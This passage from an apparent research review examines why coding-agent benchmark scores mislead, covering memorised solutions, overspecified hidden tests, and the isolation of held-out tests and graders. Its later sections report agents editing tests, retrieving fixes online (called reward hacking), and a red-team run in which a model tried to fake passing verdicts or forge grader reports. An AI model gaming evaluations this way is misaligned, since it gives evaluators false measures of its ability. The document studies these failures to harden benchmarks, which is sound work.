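| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the model did about four to five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the other benchmarks. That comparison is probably unfair, because fixes in the other benchmarks probably change several files, and naming every one of them is harder. The first two columns are far apart on those benchmarks but close together on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most of its fixes change a single file.

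The second column is a better comparison. If anything, it favours the other benchmarks, since a fix that changes several files gives the model more chances to name one. The model still found a file for 73% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 34% to 43% in the other benchmarks. With the file list, though, it did slightly better on the January batch of SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified. Its main advantage on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to have been that it already knew the file names.

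Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's own tasks have probably leaked, because the models should know other popular projects too. This is plausible, but projects also differ in how predictably they name their files and in how often their bug reports mention a file. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), an earlier study that they describe, had a similar result. OpenAI's o3 named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench, while no model exceeded 53% on outside projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites the same study as finding that models reproduce SWE-bench's reference solutions far more often than comparable code from elsewhere.

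An agent that remembers which file to open still has to write the repair. In the calculation, this kind of memory raises *a* and *b* on the tasks that don't pass automatically, rather than adding to those that do. Because it helps with both the feedback tests and the held-out tests, it may not show up in the gap.

### Does code that matches the original pass more often?

Most of these studies check whether models remember tasks, but not whether they score higher on those tasks. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required and the issue text left out, but it gives no figures. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for such a comparison. In each of the benchmark's 186 tasks, an agent builds a complete program from a written specification. The tasks come from public GitHub projects,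 but engineers working with a language model wrote new hidden tests for them. The models evaluated may have trained on the original code, but are unlikely to have trained on the tests.

To measure copying, Ding and colleagues cut the agent's code and the original code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens. They then calculated the share of the agent's runs that also appear in the original:

$$\text{containment}=\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|},$$

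where *G*₁₂ is the collection of runs from the agent's code and *R*₁₂ the collection from the reference solution. A short phrase that every programmer writes won't fill 12 tokens very often, so a value above 50% is a strong sign of recall.

Eight of the 13 models never exceeded 50% overlap on any task. Three Claude models regularly did, with maximums around 98%. If remembering the solutions had let these three models pass automatically, their success rates on the high-overlap tasks should have been near 100%.

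| Model | Tasks with over 50% containment | Success rate on those tasks compared with the rest | Success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | −0.6 points | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | +9.6 points | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | +5.3 points | 51.9% |

Applying these differences to the overall scores gives success rates of roughly 65%, 76% and 57% on the high-overlap tasks, so even code that consisted largely of the original often failed a test. The differences could also easily be due to chance, because the standard error is around ten points with about 25 tasks in one group, 160 in the other, and one pass or fail per task.

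Even if none of the 9.6-point advantage on the 25 high-overlap tasks were due to chance, it would add only about 1.3 points to Claude Opus 5's benchmark score, because those tasks are 13% of the total. GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 14.4% containment and still solved 61.2% of the tasks.

Copied code can fail partly because containment measures how much of the agent's code came from the original, not how much of the original the agent reproduced. An agent that remembers half of a program perfectly and writes little else gets a high containment value, but its program lacks half the features. The agents usually wrote much less code than the original projects contain. A task also counts as solved only if every test passes, and the median original has 7,360 lines, so there are many chances to make a mistake. A typical SWE-bench fix changes about 33 lines, so recall may help more there.

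The comparison could also understate the value of memory. Models may remember large, well-known projects best, and those may be the hardest to rebuild. If memory raised the success rate on those tasks from 40% to 65%, the benefit would be large, but the comparison would show no difference. If a model remembered how a program worked but wrote it in its own words, its solution would have low containment and be counted in the comparison group.

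### Passing solutions that differ from the original

*SWE Atlas* compares agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions and concludes that the agents didn't reproduce them word for word. It uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines that two patches share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. Identical patches score 1. On refactoring tasks, where an agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour, the average score was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that asked for new tests, the average was between 0.08 and 0.11.

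The refactoring results share more than the third to a half of added lines that *SWE Atlas* describes, because shared lines count only once in the total. If two patches have the same length, a similarity of 0.51 means that each shares about 68% of its lines with the other, and 0.35 means about 52%. Much of this overlap could arise without memorization. Refactoring moves existing lines to new places, and most of the tasks specify the new code's interface, so two programmers working separately would also produce many of the same lines.

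The low figures for test writing are stronger evidence against word-for-word copying than the refactoring figures, because the refactoring average can't rule out a few near-perfect copies among many original solutions. *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that its check doesn't prove that the models had no memory of the solutions. A model can also remember a method and write different code, which would pass both halves of a split just as well as a copy would.

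Anthropic tried removing tasks whose solutions models may have memorised from the SWE-bench results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary of the card, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. It looked for identical code and distinctive comments, and made allowance for lines any competent programmer would write. If any model's patch looked memorised, Anthropic dropped the task for every model. At the reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

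So remembered solutions that the screen flagged don't explain most of that lead. The result is weaker evidence about either model's score on its own, since memorising the same tasks could inflate both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged. The screen also can't flag a solution that a model remembered and reworded.

### Exposure without recall

A model doesn't remember everything in its training data, and it may not be able to use what it does remember. *ProgramBench Vetted*, by Vetto, a company that builds coding tasks, compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to answer that B is A. Similarly, a model that has read a program's source code may not recall it when it sees only how the program behaves.

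Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, compared how two older models with public training data, LLaMA and StarCoder, performed on examples from that data and on altered versions. Having seen a description and its matching code together in training raised code-generation scores on the originals by 5.6% to 21.8%. Having seen only the code, or the description and the code in separate places, made no measurable difference.

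In a GitHub project, the issue and the code that fixed it are usually in different places, so on this evidence a repository alone might inflate a score only slightly. But a published benchmark file places each problem next to its solution, and discussions of the fix may do the same. The evidence is also limited because Yang and colleagues measured how closely the generated text resembled the expected text instead of running tests, and because today's models are far more capable than the two they studied.

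A common older argument for ignoring contamination is weaker. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) repeats the original SWE-bench paper's claim that a task's difficulty is unrelated to the date of its issue. That would be informative if many of the issues were newer than the models. But according to another study that Prathifkumar and colleagues cite, 94% of SWE-bench's issues are older than the training cutoffs of the most common models (the dates when their training data ends). If nearly all the tasks could have been in the training data, their dates would not separate the remembered ones from the rest.

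### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have deliberately trained a model on a repository and then compared its scores on feedback tests and held-out tests, which would be the direct way to settle the question. The available comparisons are mostly observational, so the problems a model has seen may also be easier than the ones it hasn't. For example, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, notes that models score higher on benchmark problems that overlap with public training data, but those may also be the most ordinary problems, which a model would find easier anyway. Choosing at random what the model sees avoids this confound. Several researchers have done this with shorter problems, or have deliberately leaked a whole test set of them.

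In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) trained small models on some or all of HumanEval or MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. The table gives the chance that a model solved a problem at least once in three attempts. The rewritten problems put the original task in a new setting, such as banking or healthcare, but keep its reference solution.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
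|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 17% |
| The same model after training on leaked problems | 82% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 31% |
| The same model after training on leaked problems | 88% | 24% |

The leak raised the smaller model's score by 60 points without making it any better at programming. The model had learned answers that would also have solved the rewritten problems, but it didn't produce them once the wording changed. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, rewriting the issues hardly lowered the scores. The repository may explain the difference, because an agent still sees Django's file and function names after the issue is rewritten, and these can prompt it to recall the fix.

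Splitting HumanEval's tests would not have exposed the leak, because the 82% came from remembered solutions, which would have passed any half of the tests.

How often a model has to see an answer before its score rises depends heavily on the model and the training. In *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's score inflation on HumanEval grew from 0.13 after one exposure to 0.36 after five. The models in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) needed many more exposures. The researchers trained models with at most 344 million parameters from scratch and mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the data. Up to ten copies had little effect on the share of problems solved, but about 100 raised it close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back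 to almost zero.

Memorised answers also became less reliable as they got longer. The longest solutions in the mathematics test had 1,949 tokens. Many bug fixes are shorter than that, but E2E-SWE programs are many times longer, which fits the finding that copied code there often failed.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on half the problems in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. When they trained it on exact copies of MBPP problems, its score rose by 17 points on the half it had seen and by 9 points on the other half. They split the tasks, not the tests within each task, so the 9-point rise isn't a held-out result in the sense used here. But it complicates comparisons like the one in E2E-SWE. If training on some tasks also raises scores on others from the same benchmark, the difference between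 remembered and other tasks understates the inflation on the remembered ones, which in this case would appear to be 8 points instead of 17.

The best template for the missing experiment is *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairs of language models on the same text, except that one model in each pair also received inserted passages, including questions from several tests. Each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Because the questions otherwise differ only by chance, comparing those with different numbers of copies shows the effect of exposure. The models memorised less when the same passages made up a smaller part of the training data, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training.

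A researcher could do the same with code. The tasks would have to come from repositories that the model had never seen. Each task would go at random into one of four groups, which differ in what the researcher adds to the training data. The model would then attempt every task in an ordinary refinement loop with a disjoint split. If the argument in this section is right, the scores should change as follows:

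| Added to the training data | Feedback score | Held-out score | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no change | no change | no change |
| The reference solution | rises | rises | shrinks |
| The feedback tests | little change | little change | little change |
| The held-out tests | little change | rises | shrinks, and could become negative |

The feedback tests should add little because the model already gets their results during the loop. A third set of tests, which the researcher never put in the training data, would separate the second group from the fourth. Code from a remembered solution should pass these tests, while code that only satisfies the remembered held-out tests should often fail them.

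The experiment would need about 170 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the held-out success rate from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly 700 tasks from unseen repositories, more than SWE-bench Verified contains, although running a clean copy of the model on the same tasks would reduce the number.

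## Held-out tests that check unstated details

Hiding a test prevents a model from fitting its code to that test, but it also hides anything the test requires that the task description leaves out. A typical example is the name of a new function. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly may well choose another name and fail, while a model that memorized the project's code in training can use the original name. Such a test is overspecified, meaning it rejects some correct solutions because it checks a detail the description leaves open.

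Suppose the calendar library's maintainer, while correcting the leap-year rule, also added a function called `days_in_february` and used it in the test for 2100:

```python
assert days_in_february(2100) == 28
```

The user complained about 1900 and didn't mention this function. With 1900 and 2024 as feedback tests, a model that corrects `is_leap` perfectly passes both but passes only one of the two held-out tests. Its feedback gap is 50 points, the same as for the old code with a special case for 1900. A model that reproduces the maintainer's whole change from memory has no gap.

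### The parameter that GPT-5.2 remembered

The `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled in a Django task is an unstated detail of this kind. It lets a page of forms change existing records without creating new ones. A solution that did the same job under another name would fail the held-out tests.

While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." OpenAI credits the model with correctly identifying Django 4.1, though the model was unsure which of the two versions it was. The model then noted that the repository was a development version of 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet. It decided to add the parameter, expecting the hidden tests to check the new behaviour. It had remembered the parameter's name and, from memory, had a good idea of what the tests would cover.

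OpenAI found that models can also sometimes reproduce a whole fix from memory, and supplying an unstated detail requires remembering far less. But OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31 supposedly near-impossible tasks it solved. The other 30 successes could have come from memory, lucky guesses or skill.

### How common the problem is

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

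- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details. OpenAI called these tests "narrow".
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention. OpenAI called these "wide".
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

One narrow case comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to include type hints, notes in the code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. If the function is missing, Python can't load the file, so every test in it fails even if the diagrams work.

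One task from the algebra library sympy has tests that are wider than its description. The original pull request fixed three faults in one function, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are one reason for such failures, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Some of them probably do have flaws, since a model can pass an overspecified test by guessing or remembering the unstated detail.

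OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

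That 30% also includes tasks with problems other than overspecified tests. Some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The engineers labeled this the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other tasks, the description contradicted the tests. One description specified a line of text beginning with a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

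Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores.

### Judging every task

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge all the tasks in both benchmarks, not only the suspicious ones. Each model read the description and the tests, then judged whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail the fail-to-pass tests if it was written by a competent developer who knew the project but had not seen the tests or the original fix. The models scored each task from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean that some reasonable fix would fail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models gave it at least 3.

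This standard allows for details that a careful programmer would infer, such as the usual type of error for a bad input. One flagged Django task requires a detail that such a programmer would not infer. Its issue describes a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year, and the test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

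Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on 206 tasks with a known answer. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found overspecified and 4% of those known to be fine. The judges then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

Correcting the 23% for both error rates hardly changes it, but those rates come from clear cases, and borderline tasks may be harder to judge. The judges also couldn't see the repository, where existing code sometimes determines a detail that the issue leaves open. The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain, because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from that benchmark known to be fine. That figure is higher than either of OpenAI's, even though OpenAI also counted other defects.

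The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the unflagged ones. The flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether the failed solutions would pass fairer tests. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks. A language model then loosened the test requirements it classified as unstated. The new tests still had to fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution. 61% of the patches passed the new tests.

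Any test rejects fewer patches once somebody loosens it, so Aggarwal and Hu ran two comparisons with tasks that neither judge had flagged:

| Instructions to the model that loosened the tests | Failed patches that then passed, flagged tasks | Failed patches that then passed, unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Use the judges' findings | 61% | not tried |
| Decide without the findings whether to loosen anything | 49% | 0% |
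| Loosen one requirement even though the tests are fine | not tried | 29% |

The 0% partly reflects an earlier verdict, because the model that left all the unflagged tests unchanged was also one of the judges. The 29% better indicates how many patches pass only because a test became weaker. It is less than half of the 61%, so many of the rejected patches were probably correct.

One flagged task is the Django repair described earlier as a case of test overfitting. The refined code displayed ordinary JSON data properly but failed on a value that JSON cannot represent. The fix proposed in the issue calls a particular method to display the data, but code that does so fails the project's test because of that one value, which Django couldn't have stored as JSON. Aggarwal and Hu reran 20 failed patches without that part of the test, and all of them passed. A failed held-out test can therefore look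 like overfitting even when the code does everything requested in the issue.

### Unstated names and paths

Fei Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited a narrower kind of detail, using software to trace the names, file paths and fixed values that each test depends on. On examples not used to develop the software, 89.2% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real ones. Ding applied the software to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development, and to 35 published runs by coding agents.

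In 25 of the 98 stages, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description did not state and an agent could not have inferred. Groups of code and tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. To check that a missing name could cause a failure by itself, Ding removed one hidden name at a time from the reference solution. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

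Ding also audited four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had tests that checked unstated details in benchmarks that used release notes or a language model's summaries as task descriptions, but almost none did in benchmarks whose builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Builders who write their own tasks can still make this mistake. Siddeeq and colleagues audited CodeAssay and found 28 cases of tests requiring unstated behaviour.

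A model can pass a test of an unstated detail by guessing, by inferring the detail from the repository or by remembering it. Aggarwal and Hu do not establish how often each happens. They suggest asking models to produce the details from the issue, with and without the repository, and comparing models released at different times. Ding's evidence for memory is stronger, because an agent could not infer the names and paths in the 25 stages, and agents that reproduced the original project's names had an advantage on the affected tests.

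Even so, models evidently don't remember most of these details. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, the submission that gained the most from looser tests used GPT-5.2, the model that had remembered `edit_only`. Under the looser tests, the submission passed 60 tasks that it had previously failed.

### Scores move more than rankings

Removing the affected tests changed agents' scores on individual repositories but did not substantially change Ding's ranking of them. Aggarwal and Hu's results seem at first to disagree, because if every patch that passed the looser tests counted as correct, each of their 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks and 28 would change rank, one by ten places.

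But those 30 submissions were already close together before the change, each having solved between 353 and 396 tasks. The rank correlation between their order before and after the change is about 0.87 (1 would mean an identical order), so the broad order stayed the same. The ten best are even closer. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that only 3.6 points separate first from tenth place on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. None of the other nine is statistically distinguishable from the leader, so almost any change to the tests would reorder the ten.

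Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, saw the same pattern after repairing various defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the correlation between their rankings before and after the repairs was 0.958.

A stable ranking is useful to someone choosing between models, but it does not show that memorization has no effect on their scores. If all the leading models have memorized Django's names about equally well, removing the tests that depend on those names will not change their order.

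### Completing the description

*Relic* (2026) states the principle for a fair test: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a description asks for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a hidden test may use a JSON file that the model has never seen, but it should not also require the program to read YAML, another file format.

The most direct remedy is to add the missing requirements to the description. For the calendar library, the builder would write that the solution must include `days_in_february(year)`. The builder then has to decide how much else to reveal. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes a rule that reveals a new name only if the reference solution defines it and the tests use it, or if the tests define it and the reference solution uses it. The description gives each such name's location and signature (the arguments it takes),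 but not how it works.

One task in SWE-Bench Pro requires code that chooses a language setting in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The short version of the hint gives the function's name, `get_best_parsable_locale`, its file and its arguments. The long version also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. These details are a large part of the solution.

The researchers tried several amounts of detail on 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash gave these results:

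| Added to the issue | Tasks solved (of 68) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 |
| Names | 15 |
| Names, locations and signatures | 20 |
| The same, with descriptions of how the code should behave | 49 |

The result in the last row is doubtful, because the model solved only 19 tasks when the researchers gave it the same kinds of information in a different layout, and they ran each version just once. The gain from names, locations and signatures is more convincing, because two other models also improved, from 2 to 10 tasks and from 38 to 50. On three other Python benchmarks, the same information made little difference.

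A list of names doesn't cover every unstated detail. For example, a function's signature wouldn't show that a date field must return "0-0-0". Adding such details one by one makes the description longer and gives away more of the answer. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) had the opposite problem, and blanked out passages that contained hints about the implementation in 56 of its 202 task descriptions.

More text also creates more chances for mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro already gives models a list of requirements and a description of the interface, yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged more tasks in it than in SWE-bench Verified. The task with the missing space had a detailed but incorrect description. Giving a model the original function name may also help it remember the original code, and the comparison above can't separate that effect from the benefit of a clearer task.

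A builder who writes new tests can avoid much of this by starting from the requirements. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-game programming, matches 1,032 of its 1,114 hidden tests to requirements in the task descriptions. Its developers also revised the tests and instructions in response to failures in trial runs. Those runs used the same eleven agent configurations as the later evaluation, so the revisions probably removed the obstacles those agents met and may have missed others.

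### Relaxing or removing the test

The builder can instead change the test and leave the description alone. In the calendar library, `assert not is_leap(2100)` would check the same rule without the new function. In *Longtail-SWE*, one test required code to convert one representation of text into another, which the task never asked for. After the builders removed that requirement, three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 that had failed passed.

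Other cases are less clear. A user asked for pylint to stop storing its data in a folder directly under the home directory and to follow a published standard. According to the issue, that standard puts data in `~/.local/share`. The project's test requires a different folder, one meant for temporary files. None of the 30 top submissions passed it, and all 30 passed after Aggarwal and Hu's model loosened it. But the loosened test accepts almost any path containing "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, although nothing in the issue suggests using that path.

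The comparison with unflagged tasks shows how often a looser test might let bad code through. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 patches that passed after the forced loosening. Aggarwal and Hu read some of those patches. In four of the five tasks, the patches they read fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one, so the deleted requirement had been checking something useful. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain of 33 to 60 tasks per submission as an upper limit.

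A model that remembers the reference solution can use it to pass even a well-chosen looser test, since the reference solution must still pass. The looser test only removes the penalty for correct solutions that differ from the reference.

Discarding the whole task is safer, but it removes long tasks disproportionately. In SWE-bench Verified, the judges flagged 13% of the tasks that engineers expected to take under 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take over an hour. Dropping every flagged task would leave only 19 of the 45 longest tasks, and the best models are already hard to tell apart on this benchmark.

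Finding the faulty tests also takes a lot of work, and reading them is not always enough. Dan and colleagues first had a language model compare each description in SWE-Bench Pro with its tests and reference solution. They then ran four agent configurations on every task and had a model examine the failures. This second step found 39 tasks that the first had missed, bringing the total flagged to 200.

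### Moving a test to the feedback side

A benchmark with a refinement loop can also let the model see a test that reveals the interface. For the calendar library, the builder could make the 2100 test a feedback test and hold out the 1900 test, which calls only `is_leap`. The feedback test would show that `days_in_february` is required, and the held-out test would still check the century rule.

This works best when several tests use the same interface. The builder can show the simplest one and hold out the more demanding ones. Zhao and colleagues divide SpecBench's tests in a similar way.

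Any test the model can read also includes the expected answer, so the model can fit its code to that test. In the calendar example, it could make `days_in_february` return 28 for every year. Both held-out tests would still pass, because neither calls that function. To catch this, the builder would need a held-out test of `days_in_february`, perhaps for 2024.

Many unstated details have only one test. For example, only one test checks that the date field returns "0-0-0". Showing that test to the model would give away the answer and leave no held-out test for that detail. In such cases, the benchmark builder has to state the requirement or relax the test.

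## Keeping the held-out tests out of reach

A disjoint split doesn't help if the model can find the held-out tests while it works. If the builder of the calendar benchmark holds out the tests for 2100 and 2000 but leaves their file in a folder the model can open, the model can read them and write code to fit. The maintainer's corrected line must also be out of reach, because a model that copied it would pass every test.

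Grading needs protection too, because a benchmark usually has to run the agent's code to test it. If that code runs where the tests and their results are stored, it can change them.

### From the workspace to the verdict

Two recent designs handle these problems differently. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 tasks that need outside knowledge or changes across much of a project. SplitBench, introduced in *Who Grades the Agent?* (November 2026), changes how existing benchmarks grade their tasks. A correction to `is_leap` would go through the following stages.

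The agent starts in a workspace with the old code and the feedback tests for 1900 and 2024. The workspace must not contain the project's later history. Chen and colleagues delete all git records from after the task's starting point but keep the earlier ones, which a real developer could have read. Tasks that span several projects need more care with dates. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents consult up to 20 neighbouring projects, each in a version no newer than the oldest starting point among the projects they have to change. Stray files can also reveal answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in 2025 that a configuration file had exposed the solution to one of its security challenges. CAISI learned of the leak only after agents had found it.

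An agent with network access may also find the answer online. In BeyondSWE, Chen and colleagues wanted to measure whether web search helps agents write code, so they had to leave the agents online. They blocked search results and commands that led to the project being repaired, and left the rest of the web open. SplitBench lets the agent reach only the sites on a task's list. A blocklist leaves more of the agent's normal tools working, but it misses any copy of the answer that the builder doesn't know about. With search and a prompt that encouraged its use, GPT-5.4's average score in BeyondSWE rose from 48.5 to 56.7, and some of that gain could have come from answers that the blocklist missed. A list of allowed sites is safer, but a package server on the list may also carry later releases of the project that include the fix.

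When the agent stops, the grader saves the files the agent changed. SplitBench saves changes only in the folders where the agent is expected to work, and leaves out test files. In the calendar library, it would save the file containing `is_leap` but not any tests the agent had written or edited. It also doesn't keep programs the agent left running or software the agent installed elsewhere.

The grader then copies the saved files into a fresh container. Chen and colleagues restore every test file to its original state before running the tests. CAISI found that several models had edited tests in SWE-bench Verified, but none gained from it because the scoring system restores the tests first. Restoring files also helps honest agents. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs in which the old SWE-Bench Pro grader could not install the hidden tests because the agent had edited one of their supporting files.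 In at least one of the affected tasks, every correct solution had to edit that file.

A fresh container still runs the agent's code next to the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which the grader ran in a separate, clean container, and the strongest attacker succeeded in 63% of its attempts. SplitBench therefore keeps the expected answers out of the container. For the calendar library, it would send the year 2100 into the container, where a small program called an adapter would run `is_leap(2100)` and return the result. A trusted program outside, called the Oracle, would compare that result with the right answer. A false report that all tests had passed would not count as a pass, because the Oracle checks values. But code that guessed at random would get both held-out years right a quarter of the time, so this design still needs tests whose answers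 are hard to guess.

Finally, the verdict goes to the people running the benchmark, not to the agent. Any result the agent could act on would turn the held-out tests into feedback tests and increase the possible error in the score, as calculated earlier.

### What SplitBench measured

Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 converted 180 of the 202 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. More than half of the other 22 depended on special system access, a program left running or a speed target.

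The converted tasks gave nearly the same results as the originals. In 1,374 comparisons, the original grader and SplitBench graded the same files and agreed 98.7% of the time. Of the 18 disagreements, 12 arose because the original grader used test files that the agent had changed or added. In another five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes.

The researchers then instructed Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. It made one attempt at each task with a description of SplitBench, and another with the grader's code as well, though never with the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The others ended as follows:

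| Outcome | Description only | Grader's code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only published answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |

None of the 64 passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. However, the instructions ruled out attacks on the container and the network controls, so the experiment did not test those parts. It also used only one attacking model.

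Weak tests account for 47 of the passes, and better isolation would not have prevented them. One task, for example, asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. *BenchShield* (2026) also found that running the grader in a separate environment did not help with weak tests or with graders that treat errors as passes, although it closed most of the routes to an unearned pass on four of the seven dimensions studied.

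The converting agents wrote 429 attacks as checks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easily an agent could tamper with the original grading. SplitBench rejected all 429, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected its attacks.

The protection is also incomplete for tests of existing behaviour. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the test software's own report on these tests, because converting thousands of them by hand would be impractical. An agent could forge that report to hide that it had broken something, but its code would still need to return the right values for the new feature.

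### How much open access raises scores

Agents seemed to look up the answer only rarely in 2025. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reported that agents had succeeded by finding newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs.

Jain reported a much larger effect a year later in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from the company Cursor. Jain ran models on SWE-Bench Pro twice, the second time without the project's history and with network access only to approved package servers. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

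Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its model Composer competes with the others in the study, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. Composer lost the most points on SWE-Bench Pro, but the results still support the case for CursorBench.

A model that reviewed the transcripts flagged 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs as having retrieved the fix. Those runs account for about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when Jain restricted access. Opus therefore seems able to pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, whether through skill or memory. The restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, so some of the 14 points may have come from runs that never retrieved the fix.

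The problem may not keep growing. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, in samples of 49, but then fell with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The runs did not all have the same access to the network and project history, so the comparison between models is less certain.

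The same precautions matter when training a model on coding tasks, because a model that earns rewards by finding answers may learn to look for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submission in a separate environment and removing later history from the training tasks. A second model checked the submissions that passed, and any it judged to be successful hacks earned no reward.

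### What leaves the benchmark after a run

Commercial models usually run on the provider's servers, so the provider receives everything the model reads. This includes the full text of the feedback tests if the model can read them. Even if the model sees only error messages, these may contain test inputs and the right answers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) uses the term "indirect data leaking" for benchmark data that reaches a model's developer this way and may end up in later training. The developer would find such data hard to filter out, because researchers often add instructions to it or reword it.

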